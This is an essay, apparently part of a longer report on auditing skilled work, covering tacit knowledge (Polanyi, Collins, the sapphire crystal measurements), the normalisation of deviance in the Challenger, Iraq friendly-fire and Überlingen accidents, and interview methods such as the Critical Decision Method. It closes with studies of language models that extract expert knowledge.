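In her 1985 thesis, Suchman extended the argument from office rules to plans of every kind. She argued that people use plans as resources for action, alongside whatever they find in front of them, and that plans do not determine what they do. Many artificial intelligence researchers at the time assumed that a plan in a person's head directs what the person does. Suchman compared plans to maps, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. Her 1987 book gives the example of someone planning to take a canoe down rapids. The plan helps to put the canoe in a good position, and from there the paddler relies on skill.

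Her evidence came from people using a large photocopier with a built-in help system. The system inferred what users were trying to do from the few actions it could detect. One woman had copied the first page of a document and thought she had to repeat the whole procedure for each page, so she put the second page into the feeder. The machine detected only that the feeder held a document, treated it as the first page left behind after copying, and displayed an instruction to remove it. She was stuck, waiting for the machine to copy the page while it waited for her to take the page out. Someone standing beside her would have seen the problem immediately.

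This shows how badly a fixed plan performs when nothing corrects it. It is weaker evidence about plans themselves, because the copier could also detect very little. A sensor that could tell one page from another would have resolved this impasse, though probably not the next one.

Suchman's map comparison also shows why an incomplete description can still be useful. A map that reproduced every stone would not help a traveller. Her transcript of the accounts office describes situated practice, and people who have never worked there can follow how the clerk solved the problem. An auditor can reasonably ask for descriptions of that quality. Whether a particular omission matters depends on what kind of knowledge has been left out.

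### Polanyi and the sapphire crystals

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". His best-known statement, from 1966, is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Practical knowledge* lists some of his examples, such as riding a bicycle, feeling one's way with a blind man's stick, and seeing what matters in an X-ray picture. Polanyi also claimed, more strongly, that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable. This agrees with the argument about rules, since any text needs a reader who can already understand it. Neither claim helps much in deciding which parts of a radiologist's unspoken knowledge she could put into words.

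Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, made more progress by studying how scientists pass on a technique. His first paper, in 1974, found that physicists learning to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser, needed contact with someone who already knew how. His later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), follows one measurement in much more detail.

The more slowly a sapphire crystal's vibrations die away, the higher its quality factor, or Q. Physicists cared about Q because a material with a very high Q would suit the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had claimed Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had achieved a Q above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

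In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Chekhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after one more week of work the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating, and time the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. The Glasgow group had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before each run. Chekhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum for the trial runs, which let him do more of them. He also used a much shorter thread, which made it easier to avoid lengths that drained energy from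 the crystal. He could have explained both habits in a sentence or two, but he had no reason to think anyone needed telling, and the Glasgow group did not know to ask.

Greasing the thread was harder to explain. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. One physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough". Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had the right skin, and their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

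Some of this was already in print. In a 1985 book, the Moscow team mentioned the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. The book also contained a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily have taken as schematic. The Glasgow group still used a different grease until they watched Chekhov. Putting a detail into words doesn't ensure that readers will see how much it matters.

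But personal contact was not strictly necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire. Collins accepts that scientists can reinvent a method or find a new one, but thinks they ordinarily need to learn it from someone.

Personal contact also built trust, which can be misplaced. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian figure after a few days in Moscow, before they had seen a high reading. They still believed it after three weeks of failed attempts on a crystal Chekhov had left with them, and even after he wrote that he had been mistaken about the crystal's quality. They turned out to be right, but a careful and likeable team with a wrong result might have convinced them just as quickly. An auditor who spends weeks among a company's staff could be misled in the same way.

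The leader of the Glasgow team had one better reason. When Chekhov predicted that a change to the apparatus would make the reading worse, the team tried it and the reading got worse. An auditor could test an expert this way without acquiring any of the expert's skill, by writing down the predictions and checking them later.

Collins also found that scientists could write down how difficult a skill is, even where the skill itself was hard to describe. He suggests that a paper might report, for example, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs. The Glasgow group said the most important thing they learned from Chekhov was patience, and figures like these would have told them in advance how much they needed.

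### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from being put into words. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person doesn't know, as with Chekhov's short thread. Collins counts much of what the laser builders had to learn as relational. The category therefore includes most unrecorded knowledge and withheld knowledge, as well as habits whose importance nobody has yet noticed.

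Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle explain it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person gets it by taking part in the group's life. His example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, because that depends on what the people around the baker will accept. Collins says nobody can put collective tacit knowledge into words "as far as we can foresee".

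Critics have attacked both of Collins's deeper categories, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins conflates a process with a person's knowledge of it. The objection has force in the somatic case, because a physicist's equations for a bicycle describe the process of riding but not what the rider knows, and a rider who learned them would still fall off at first. The collective kind is contentious because Collins places it in society, somewhat as if people were neurons in a larger brain. Keith Taber titled his 2013 review of Collins's book *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. An auditor may not have to settle where such knowledge resides, since a newcomer picks up the baker's standard by working among bakers and their customers in either case.

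### The case against the concept, and the case for conversion

Kjeld Schmidt, who studies how people cooperate through computers, would stop using the term "tacit knowledge" and the vocabulary around it. In *The Trouble with 'Tacit Knowledge'* (2012), he calls the idea "a conceptual muddle" that makes practical knowledge mysterious. He also objects to any framework that sorts knowledge into kinds, and wants researchers to study how people at work instruct, advise and correct one another.

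The sapphire story supports him well. A week of Chekhov trying things, warning people and being watched helped the people in Glasgow, whereas calling the Russian technique tacit would not have. At Athis Mons, too, the controllers who taught apprentices all day were unusually good at explaining what they did. When people teach, they regularly say things they would never write in a manual.

Collins concedes part of this. He admits that his own earlier writing mixed the three kinds together, and says that they usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them. They are therefore poor labels for a whole job or expert, but an auditor can use them to guess why a particular explanation has failed, and can easily revise the guess. Watching the teaching, as Schmidt advises, is probably the best way to find out which guess is right.

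Writers on knowledge management are far more hopeful that tacit knowledge can be put into words. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, whose work did most to spread the idea of tacit knowledge among managers, hold that a company can convert it into explicit knowledge. Their best-known example is a home bread-making machine that kneaded badly until one of its developers trained with a hotel baker, noticed how he twisted the dough, and helped the engineers imitate the movement. Much of the sapphire technique has also been made explicit. Collins's paper now records Chekhov's thread lengths, pumping times and grease, and a group that starts from it is much better off than Glasgow was in 1998. Collins's own scheme partly supports this view, since he holds that two of his three kinds of tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit.

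Haridimos Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, replies that the idea of conversion rests on a misreading of Polanyi, who held that some part of tacit knowledge can never be put into words. Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, likewise accuses management studies of squandering Polanyi's insight. Faithfulness to Polanyi is not a strong argument by itself, because he could have been wrong. Tsoukas's own account is more useful. He thinks people can articulate a skill, though never completely, when something obstructs it and they have to stop and consider what they were doing, as happened to the clerk with the missing page.

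Conversion therefore works well for relational knowledge and for parts of a bodily skill that an engineer or a novice can isolate. It works least well for judging what a group would accept, because applying a written standard requires the same judgement. An outsider can't tell at first which kind of knowledge he is dealing with, so it makes sense to start by asking a question. If the answer is "you get a feel for it", he can ask for a demonstration, which will show whether the ability is real even if he never acquires it. Membership, meaning working in the group long enough to share its standards, takes months and risks misplaced trust. The table applies these distinctions to cases from the control rooms, offices and laboratories, though several of the assignments are debatable.

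| What someone knows | Kind | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| That the Maastricht controllers ignored their electronic strips | Relational: the visitors' host did not know | A question, put to the controllers themselves |
| Anthropic's private caveat about how far AI had sped up its research | Relational: the company withheld it from the public | A question backed by a right to see the internal report |
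| That a short thread and a poorer vacuum save time in measuring sapphire | Relational: neither group realised what the other lacked | A better question, which may occur to the auditor only after watching |
| How much grease to leave on the thread | Partly relational, perhaps partly somatic | A demonstration, with the measured Q as a check |
| How to keep count of a column of strips by handling them | Probably somatic | A demonstration, with students for comparison |
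| When a receptionist may take an applicant out of order | Relational as to the reason, collective as to whether it is good enough | A question for the reason, and membership to judge it |
| How imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable | Collective | Membership, or separate verdicts from several bakers on the same loaves |

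## When unwritten practice is itself the hazard

The Moscow physicists had a measurement that showed their technique worked. People who run dangerous operations seldom do. A controller who takes a shortcut on a quiet night and one who shows good judgement will both finish the shift without an accident, and both will credit their experience. An auditor who accurately records what they do may therefore record an error as expertise.

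### Challenger and the moving standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding these seals. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident thought managers had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

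The sociologist Diane Vaughan had a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. When a booster came back with damaged seals, engineers acknowledged the possible danger, examined the evidence, found grounds to accept the risk and formally accepted it before the shuttle flew again. Each review started from the damage the previous one had accepted, so the standard moved a long way although nobody decided to move it far. Engineers also tried to fix the problem, for example with heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that these fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

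Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not alarm people who knew the boosters well. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they understood the cause. Some damage exceeded what they had accepted, but it occurred in such unusual circumstances that they did not expect it to happen again. Other damage became so common that they took it as a sign the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flights to repair faults it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, which counts against the idea that its managers were simply gamblers.

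The rules made people more confident. Before each launch, reviewers challenged the engineers' risk assessments in a formal four-level review that anyone could attend. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their data and analysis, so they usually ratified the groups' conclusions. According to Vaughan, staff believed that by following every rule they had done everything possible for safety. The Commission, however, found that NASA had kept no record of some waivers and that managers had failed to pass problems upwards.

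Later events support Vaughan's main point. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved and revised its procedures, but it kept accepting repeated damage from falling foam until the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. The board that investigated Columbia found the same pattern. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its finding is not fully independent confirmation.

If she is right, an auditor who checked a single launch against the rules would have found little wrong. To see the problem, he would have needed to compare several years of reviews. The Commission found that NASA's staff had not analysed the flight history carefully, so the engineers who worried about cold weather on the eve of the launch lacked the data to make their case.

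### Practical drift over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisation scholar, attributed the accident to "practical drift", in which each group gradually adapts the written procedures to its own work. This does little harm while the groups have little to do with each other, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on one another, because each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

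The helicopters' radio arrangements are an example. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone and was supposed to hand them over to a second controller when they entered it. No written guidance covered helicopters in the zone, and by custom the first controller kept handling them. Leveson, Allen and Storey suggest in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that crews came to do this because helicopters usually stayed close to the border, so two handovers for a short visit seemed a waste of effort.

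That day the Black Hawks were flying to Irbil, deep inside the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the border, and the second did not know they were there. The F-15 pilots were on another frequency and had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be in the area. A standing order also required fighters to search the zone before any allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exemption, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

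The AWACS crew were working together for the first time, so the operation had put two experienced staff on board to show them how things were really done. One was on a break in the galley and the other was napping. If they had been at their posts, they might well have taught the crew to leave the helicopters with the first controller, since that was the local practice.

Drift doesn't explain everything. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and did not report an unidentified aircraft to the commander aboard the AWACS, although the rules required it. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative office, records two views of that omission. A representative of the Air Force's accident board said that such reports "may not have been common practice", while officials who ran the operation blamed poor discipline among F-15 pilots. It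 is hard to tell who was right. Leveson and colleagues point out that the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and that their explanations changed considerably within a week.

### The night shift at Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace, but only one was at his desk because his colleague had gone to rest about twenty minutes earlier.

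*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), traces the custom behind this. Zurich had once scheduled three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. When traffic was light, the third took a longer break. Staff shortages later reduced the shift to two, and the controllers kept the long break. The second controller normally came back only when traffic picked up in the morning, and the lounge was out of earshot. Management and the quality assurance staff had known about the practice for years and tolerated it.

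The break had hardly changed, but it now left one person in the room instead of two. A controller who told an auditor that nights had always worked this way would have been sincere. A single question would have brought out this unrecorded knowledge, and the auditor could then have accurately described it as the way experienced staff managed their rest.

One controller could usually cope. That night, however, technicians were working on the radar system, and the controller didn't know this had switched off the visual conflict alert. The main telephone system was off too, and the backup was faulty. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus from a second desk, on a different frequency. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. When he noticed the conflict, he told the Russian crew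 to descend, moments before their collision-avoidance system advised a climb. They obeyed him, while the Boeing's crew followed their own system's advice and also descended.

BFU treats the staffing as one cause among several, along with the late instruction, the Russian crew's decision and inconsistent rules about collision-avoidance systems. But the custom had removed the colleague who might have overheard a radio call or glanced at the other screen, as controllers did in London and Paris. The remaining assistant had no training in monitoring traffic. Assistants kept their opinions to themselves because some controllers thought assistants shouldn't comment.

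An independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety issues due to non-compliance with regulations or directives. That may well have been correct, because the night shift had no written rules beyond the roster for the custom to violate. Skyguide, which ran the centre, later accepted the criticism of its safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

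### Why a clean record misleads

In each case people departed from an earlier standard, nothing bad happened, and the departure became the new standard. People gained something immediately, whether a launch on schedule, less radio work or a few hours of rest, but gave up a safety margin they rarely needed. Newcomers then learned the practice without seeing what it had replaced.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every launch, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 98 per cent. A clean record was quite likely at either level of risk, so it gave NASA little evidence of which was closer to the truth.

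The Iraq operation had a much longer record, with more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident. But the helicopters had usually stayed near the border, so the record contained little evidence about what would happen when they flew further in. Zurich's telephones presumably worked on most of its quiet nights, so those nights also provided little evidence about what would happen when the telephones were out. A frontier AI developer that cites its experience with earlier models has a similar problem if the next model behaves differently.

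### Separating skill from drift

Insiders cannot judge on their own whether an unwritten practice is safe, because a practice that has drifted feels normal to them. The written procedure is not a sufficient standard either. NASA's staff thought they had followed theirs, Zurich had none for the night shift, and the Paris controllers constantly broke theirs to keep traffic moving safely. Even a written safety case can give false reassurance. Auditors therefore need evidence that is independent of both insiders' judgment and the written procedure.

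Incident data is an obvious place to start. The Zurich controller had been involved in an earlier incident. The company debriefed him for 30 minutes, kept no record of the discussion, and added a distance scale to the radar screens. It regarded the incident as isolated in an otherwise unblemished career. BFU also found no reason to doubt his competence, but it noticed that he had been working alone both times. In Iraq, helicopter pilots testified that six months before the shootdown they had complained about fighters locking their radar onto them.

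These warnings look clearer in hindsight. Any busy operation has near misses, and most don't lead to a disaster. It is more informative to group incidents by the practice in use and compare their frequency with how often people work that way. Even then, the data depends partly on what insiders report and what they count as an incident. Some Zurich controllers distrusted the internal reporting scheme because they feared punishment. NASA's tracking system covered only anomalies outside its existing database, so it left out damage that had become familiar.

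Comparing groups can reveal what one of them is missing. In Iraq, the head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15 squadron had not. The overall commander spent plenty of time where the work was done, but he flew with the F-16s, not the F-15s, so he saw the schedule in briefings and assumed that everybody had it. He also rode in the helicopters regularly and believed that the AWACS was monitoring them well.

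Comparing sites will not expose a weakness they share. Zurich also let controllers work alone in the daytime, under a written procedure. When Swiss investigators and the regulator questioned this after two near misses, the centre replied that it was common practice in Europe and elsewhere. Europe was short of about 12 per cent of the controllers it needed, so staff shortages may have led other centres to adopt the practice too. Comparing Zurich's own day and night shifts would have been more useful. The daytime procedure required a supervisor to check the lone controller's workload frequently, and help had to be close by. At night there was no supervisor, and the only other controller was resting in the lounge.

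New observers can notice what insiders have stopped seeing, although they may soon come to see the work the same way. They also need time and their own sources. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if engineers already considered it serious. Observers would do well to write down whatever surprises them in the first few days and ask what would have to fail for each practice to become dangerous.

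A simulator can test the answer, much as the Atlanta experiment tested work without paper strips. Zurich could have put a lone controller in a simulator with no working telephones or conflict alert, but its refresher courses included no comprehensive simulator training for emergencies. Such a test would cover only the failures someone thought to include.

### Description without grades

Many ethnomethodologists would object to calling any of this "deviance" or "drift". Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks argued in 1970 that researchers should describe people's methods without judging whether those methods are adequate or successful, a policy they called ethnomethodological indifference. An observer who judges the work needs a standard, and often takes it from the manual or from management. He might then fault the British controllers who deliberately left two aircraft on converging headings, and never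 find out why they did it. Hindsight can also distort the judgment. Vaughan accepts that the damaged seals looked like clear signals of danger only after the accident.

This is good advice for an auditor's notes, but he must also give a verdict, because other people need it when they decide whether to launch a shuttle or keep a sector open. He can still describe first and judge afterwards. A neutral description of the Zurich night shift would have recorded that one controller handled all the traffic while the only other one rested out of earshot, and a competent reader could have seen the problem from that alone. If the auditor then concludes that the practice is unsafe, he should give his standard and his evidence so that the controllers can challenge both.

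## Asking people what they know: interviews and guided recall

An auditor who wants to describe a practice before judging it can start by asking the people who do it. At Maastricht and Athis Mons, one question was enough to get controllers to describe habits that no document contained, but they already knew they had those habits. Experts asked to describe a whole task unintentionally leave out much of it, including most of the decisions. Structured interviews recover some of what they omit.

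### Why experts leave things out

Experienced surgeons no longer have to think about every movement, as trainees do. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe this as a change from declarative knowledge (facts a person can hold in mind) to procedural knowledge (the ability to perform the task). Procedural knowledge works faster and largely outside awareness. The steps blend together, and the surgeon can no longer recall them one by one for a student. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, likewise list perception and motor learning among the mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves.

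Experts may also give explanations that are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in this situation offer a plausible theory of why someone would behave that way, and believe it, without looking inward at all.

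Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report on, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that its subjects did have some access to such processes. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article as mixed, because researchers cite it constantly but no experimental programme was continuing its work. An interviewer doesn't need to settle the dispute and can simply ask what someone saw and did before asking why, since recordings can often confirm what happened but seldom why.

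### The Critical Decision Method

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly interviews and observation, for recording the judgements behind skilled work as well as its visible steps. One of the best known is the Critical Decision Method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to study decisions outside the laboratory. The interviewer asks an expert about one real incident, rather than about how they do the job in general. The two go through the incident four times in one and a half to two hours, according to Harenčárová's *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data*.

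The interviewer and the expert begin by choosing an incident that challenged the expert and in which the expert made the main decisions. The expert tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer may then tell it back in the same words and invite corrections. On the second pass, they build a timeline and mark the decision points, where the expert learned something important, acted or made a choice. On the third, the interviewer stops at each decision point and asks what the expert noticed, wanted and expected, and what else they considered doing. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether a novice would have acted differently or what mistakes were possible.

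Harenčárová's example is a paramedic crew sent to a man who was choking in a retirement home. They left the transport equipment in the ambulance because it would have slowed them down. Once he was breathing again, they drove him to hospital without waiting for a doctor, because the doctor would have needed at least ten minutes to arrive and they could reach the hospital in the same time. Harenčárová puts each decision in a table with columns for the cue, the crew's assessment, the action, the reason and the goal. Several cells are empty. Some of the missing reasons are too obvious to need stating, but an interviewer who sees an empty cell can consider whether to ask another question, and would be much more likely to miss the same gap in a story.

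The choice of incident limits what the method can find, because people remember difficult cases and drift usually happens during uneventful ones. A Zurich controller asked for a challenging incident would probably not have picked one of the many nights when a colleague slept and nothing happened. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* describes an alternative from anaesthesia, in which researchers built scenarios of complex everyday situations from their earlier observations and asked experts to reflect on them. An auditor looking for drift needs to ask about ordinary days as well.

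### Asking about one conflict

*Unravelling the intriguing risk of finished tasks* (Peukert and Martinsen, 2024) describes a near miss that suits the method. A controller cleared an arriving airliner to descend from 37,000 to 35,000 feet while another was approaching from the opposite direction at 36,000. An alert sounded when the first airliner began to descend. The controller sent it back up, but too late, and the two aircraft passed about 3 nautical miles apart.

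For *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues asked 13 Swedish controllers questions that included "How do you find the conflicts?" and "What information did you look for?" A plain interview might start the same way. The controller in the near miss could truthfully have answered that they scan the radar, compare heights and check the conflict display, but that would not explain why they overlooked this conflict.

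The Critical Decision Method would produce a timeline instead. Here the events come from Peukert and Martinsen, and the questions are an illustration.

| Decision point | What happened | What an interviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the arrival | The neighbouring sector handed it over marked "T", which allowed turns only | What did you take the letter to mean? |
| Handing over the oncoming airliner | The controller moved it to the neighbour's radio frequency, and its label turned a fainter colour | Did you expect to have to think about it again? |
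| Clearing the descent | The controller read "T" as "F", for full release, and wanted the arrival below a third aircraft | What were you looking at? Did you consider waiting? |
| Reacting to the alert | The controller sent the arrival back up about thirty seconds after the clearance | What did you think the alert was about? |

In the last pass, the interviewer could ask whether the controller would have cleared the descent if the oncoming airliner had still been on their frequency, or whether a trainee would have read the letter more carefully.

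Peukert and Martinsen suggest that the task felt complete once the controller had cleared the arrival to go below the third aircraft, because people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. They may be right, but this is the kind of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson warned about, and a controller who had read the article might sincerely repeat it. The arrival's label was covering both the oncoming airliner's label and the conflict warning, which may be a simpler explanation. An interviewer could replay the radar picture and ask the controller when they last saw the oncoming airliner.

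Meyer and colleagues used a replay like this. Air traffic controllers first handled a simulated conflict between two aircraft crossing at the same altitude, with other traffic 1,000 feet above and below to rule out the easy solutions. They then watched a recording of their screen, with a red circle showing where they had looked, and explained what they had been doing. The controllers differed greatly in the information they used, when they used it and the solution they chose. The differences were greatest when they were weighing possible solutions. The recording can correct a controller's false memory of where they looked, but the explanation for looking there still comes from the controller.

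"What if" questions can also bring out a limit that the expert never had to state. In *Applying the Model of Expert ATC Decision-Making*, Gyles and Bearman analysed an incident where one airliner was catching up with another on final approach. The controller tried speed instructions, then hoped that the tower or the pilot could keep the aircraft apart by sight. By the time the controller ordered the second aircraft to go around, it was too late to maintain the required distance. They found no sign that the controller had set a point for abandoning the landing, but they were working from an incident report, which can't show whether the controller had one in mind. An interviewer could ask the controller, "At what distance would you have sent it around?"

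### How much surgeons leave out

Most of the measurements come from surgery. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, as they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons knew they were in a study and had been told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards an interviewer questioned each surgeon closely about the film. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decision points (14 in some parts of the paper).

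While teaching, the surgeons mentioned between 46 and 61 per cent of the steps, explained how to carry out only 26 to 50 per cent of them, and described 25 to 43 per cent of the decisions. The decision points on the list included whether the patient was tolerating the procedure and how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm.

These percentages depend on which steps are on the list. Any step that no interview brought out is missing from it, so the surgeons may have left out more than the figures suggest. The list also includes items such as obtaining consent and lubricating the instrument, which a teacher might reasonably skip.

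*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improved on this design by having three other surgeons help draw up the list. The task was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Three experts left out 73 per cent of the decision steps when they taught the procedure. In a later interview, they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted and 66 per cent when asked structured questions, which still left about a third missing.

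In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the artery of the thigh. Those who described it without structured questions left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. Only one surgeon had a structured interview. That surgeon's description was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate, but part of the gain may come from the surgeon's own talent for explaining.

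The studies agree closely, but they are small and overlap. Sullivan and Clark worked on both the 2008 and the 2012 study, and the 2008 and 2014 experts came from the same university. It still seems safe to conclude that good experts commonly omit more than half of their decisions when they describe a procedure unaided. The share could be quite different in a control room or an AI laboratory.

Getting the extra detail takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of a trained analyst's work for each hour of expertise. It can be worth the time, since two randomised studies in surgery had found that trainees learned better from a curriculum based on such interviews.

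### How many experts to ask

Asking more people also helps, because they may forget different things. A simple model illustrates how much. Suppose each expert independently names a share p of the steps. The chance that all n experts miss a particular step is (1 − p)^n, so on average they will together name a share 1 − (1 − p)^n of the steps. The middle column of the table assumes that p is 30 per cent. The right-hand column assumes that there are some steps, a fifth of the total, that no expert can put into words, and that each expert names 30 per cent of the rest.

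| Experts asked | Share named if every step can be put into words | Share named if a fifth cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because research in other fields had suggested that two to five experts are enough. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months for the interviews. In the model, five experts who each name 30 per cent of the steps would together still miss a sixth of them, which seems a lot for a task where one omission can kill someone.

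Asking better questions can partly make up for interviewing fewer experts. In the 2014 study, prompting raised the average from 44 to 66 per cent. According to the formula, adding a second unprompted surgeon would have raised it to about 69 per cent, only slightly more.

Real experts are not independent, however. Surgeons who trained in the same department probably forget many of the same steps, so coverage would rise more slowly than in the table. The table's figure for sixteen experts probably doesn't apply to METR's interviews with roughly 15 Anthropic employees, because those employees presumably did different jobs and colleagues in one company can share a blind spot. An auditor would gain more from adding someone who trained elsewhere or has recently joined.

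The model also shows a problem with a common rule for ending a study, which is to stop at saturation, the point where new interviews add nothing. After sixteen interviews, a seventeenth would add about a tenth of a percentage point in either column, so the interviewer would stop at 99.7 per cent in one case and 79.7 per cent in the other. The interviewer couldn't tell from the transcripts which case applied. To find out, someone has to compare what the experts said with what they do.

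### Telling unrecorded from tacit knowledge

An auditor can use that comparison to separate the two. He can go through a recording of the work, note every action or choice that the expert did not mention in the interviews, and ask about each one directly. If the expert can then explain it, the knowledge was unrecorded. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman notes that no formal procedure would include such a rule, but the forecaster stated it easily.

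Surgeons can identify the decision about how hard to push during a colonoscopy, and a checklist now includes it, but a trainee can't learn from the checklist how much force is too much. An auditor who counted completed checklist items would record this knowledge as captured. The auditor could instead give the written description to a competent outsider and see whether the outsider performs better. If the description doesn't help, even after the expert has tried to improve it, the missing knowledge is probably tacit. The expert may also be unwilling to share it, and the auditor can't rule that out from the transcript alone.

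Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested two descriptions of expert maths tutoring. The first came from earlier researchers, who had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into three steps for responding to a pupil's mistake. For the second, Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They then gave people who had never tutored maths one description or the other, and compared their replies with those of experts on a scale from 0 to 10.

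Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview-based steps cut the gap to 0.43, and the steps the model had drawn from the conversations closed it. Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the support is weaker than it looks. The model's guidance helped the novices mainly by making their replies more caring, and the interviewed tutors had mentioned encouragement too. Their framework listed it as one of ten options, whereas the model made acknowledging the pupil's effort a separate step. The tutors had therefore put that knowledge into words but had not emphasized it.

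A further comparison limits how far the result extends. GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, and novices did about as well with it as with the interview-based steps. The model could draw on the many existing texts about teaching arithmetic, but hardly anyone has written about the habits of one control room. A model would need recordings of the work in that room, and a recording of the radio would not include a glance or a strip pushed out of line.

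Language models can also conduct the interviews. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), a model questioned simulated employees who each knew part of the description of a company database. It followed leads from one employee to the next and recovered 94.9 per cent of the information, often without reaching the person it came from. Despite the paper's title, this knowledge was unrecorded rather than tacit, because each employee could state their part when asked. Such a system could still help an auditor find out whom to ask, which was the difficulty at Maastricht. The figure would probably be lower with real employees, who forget things and worry about their jobs.

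### What the interviewer needs

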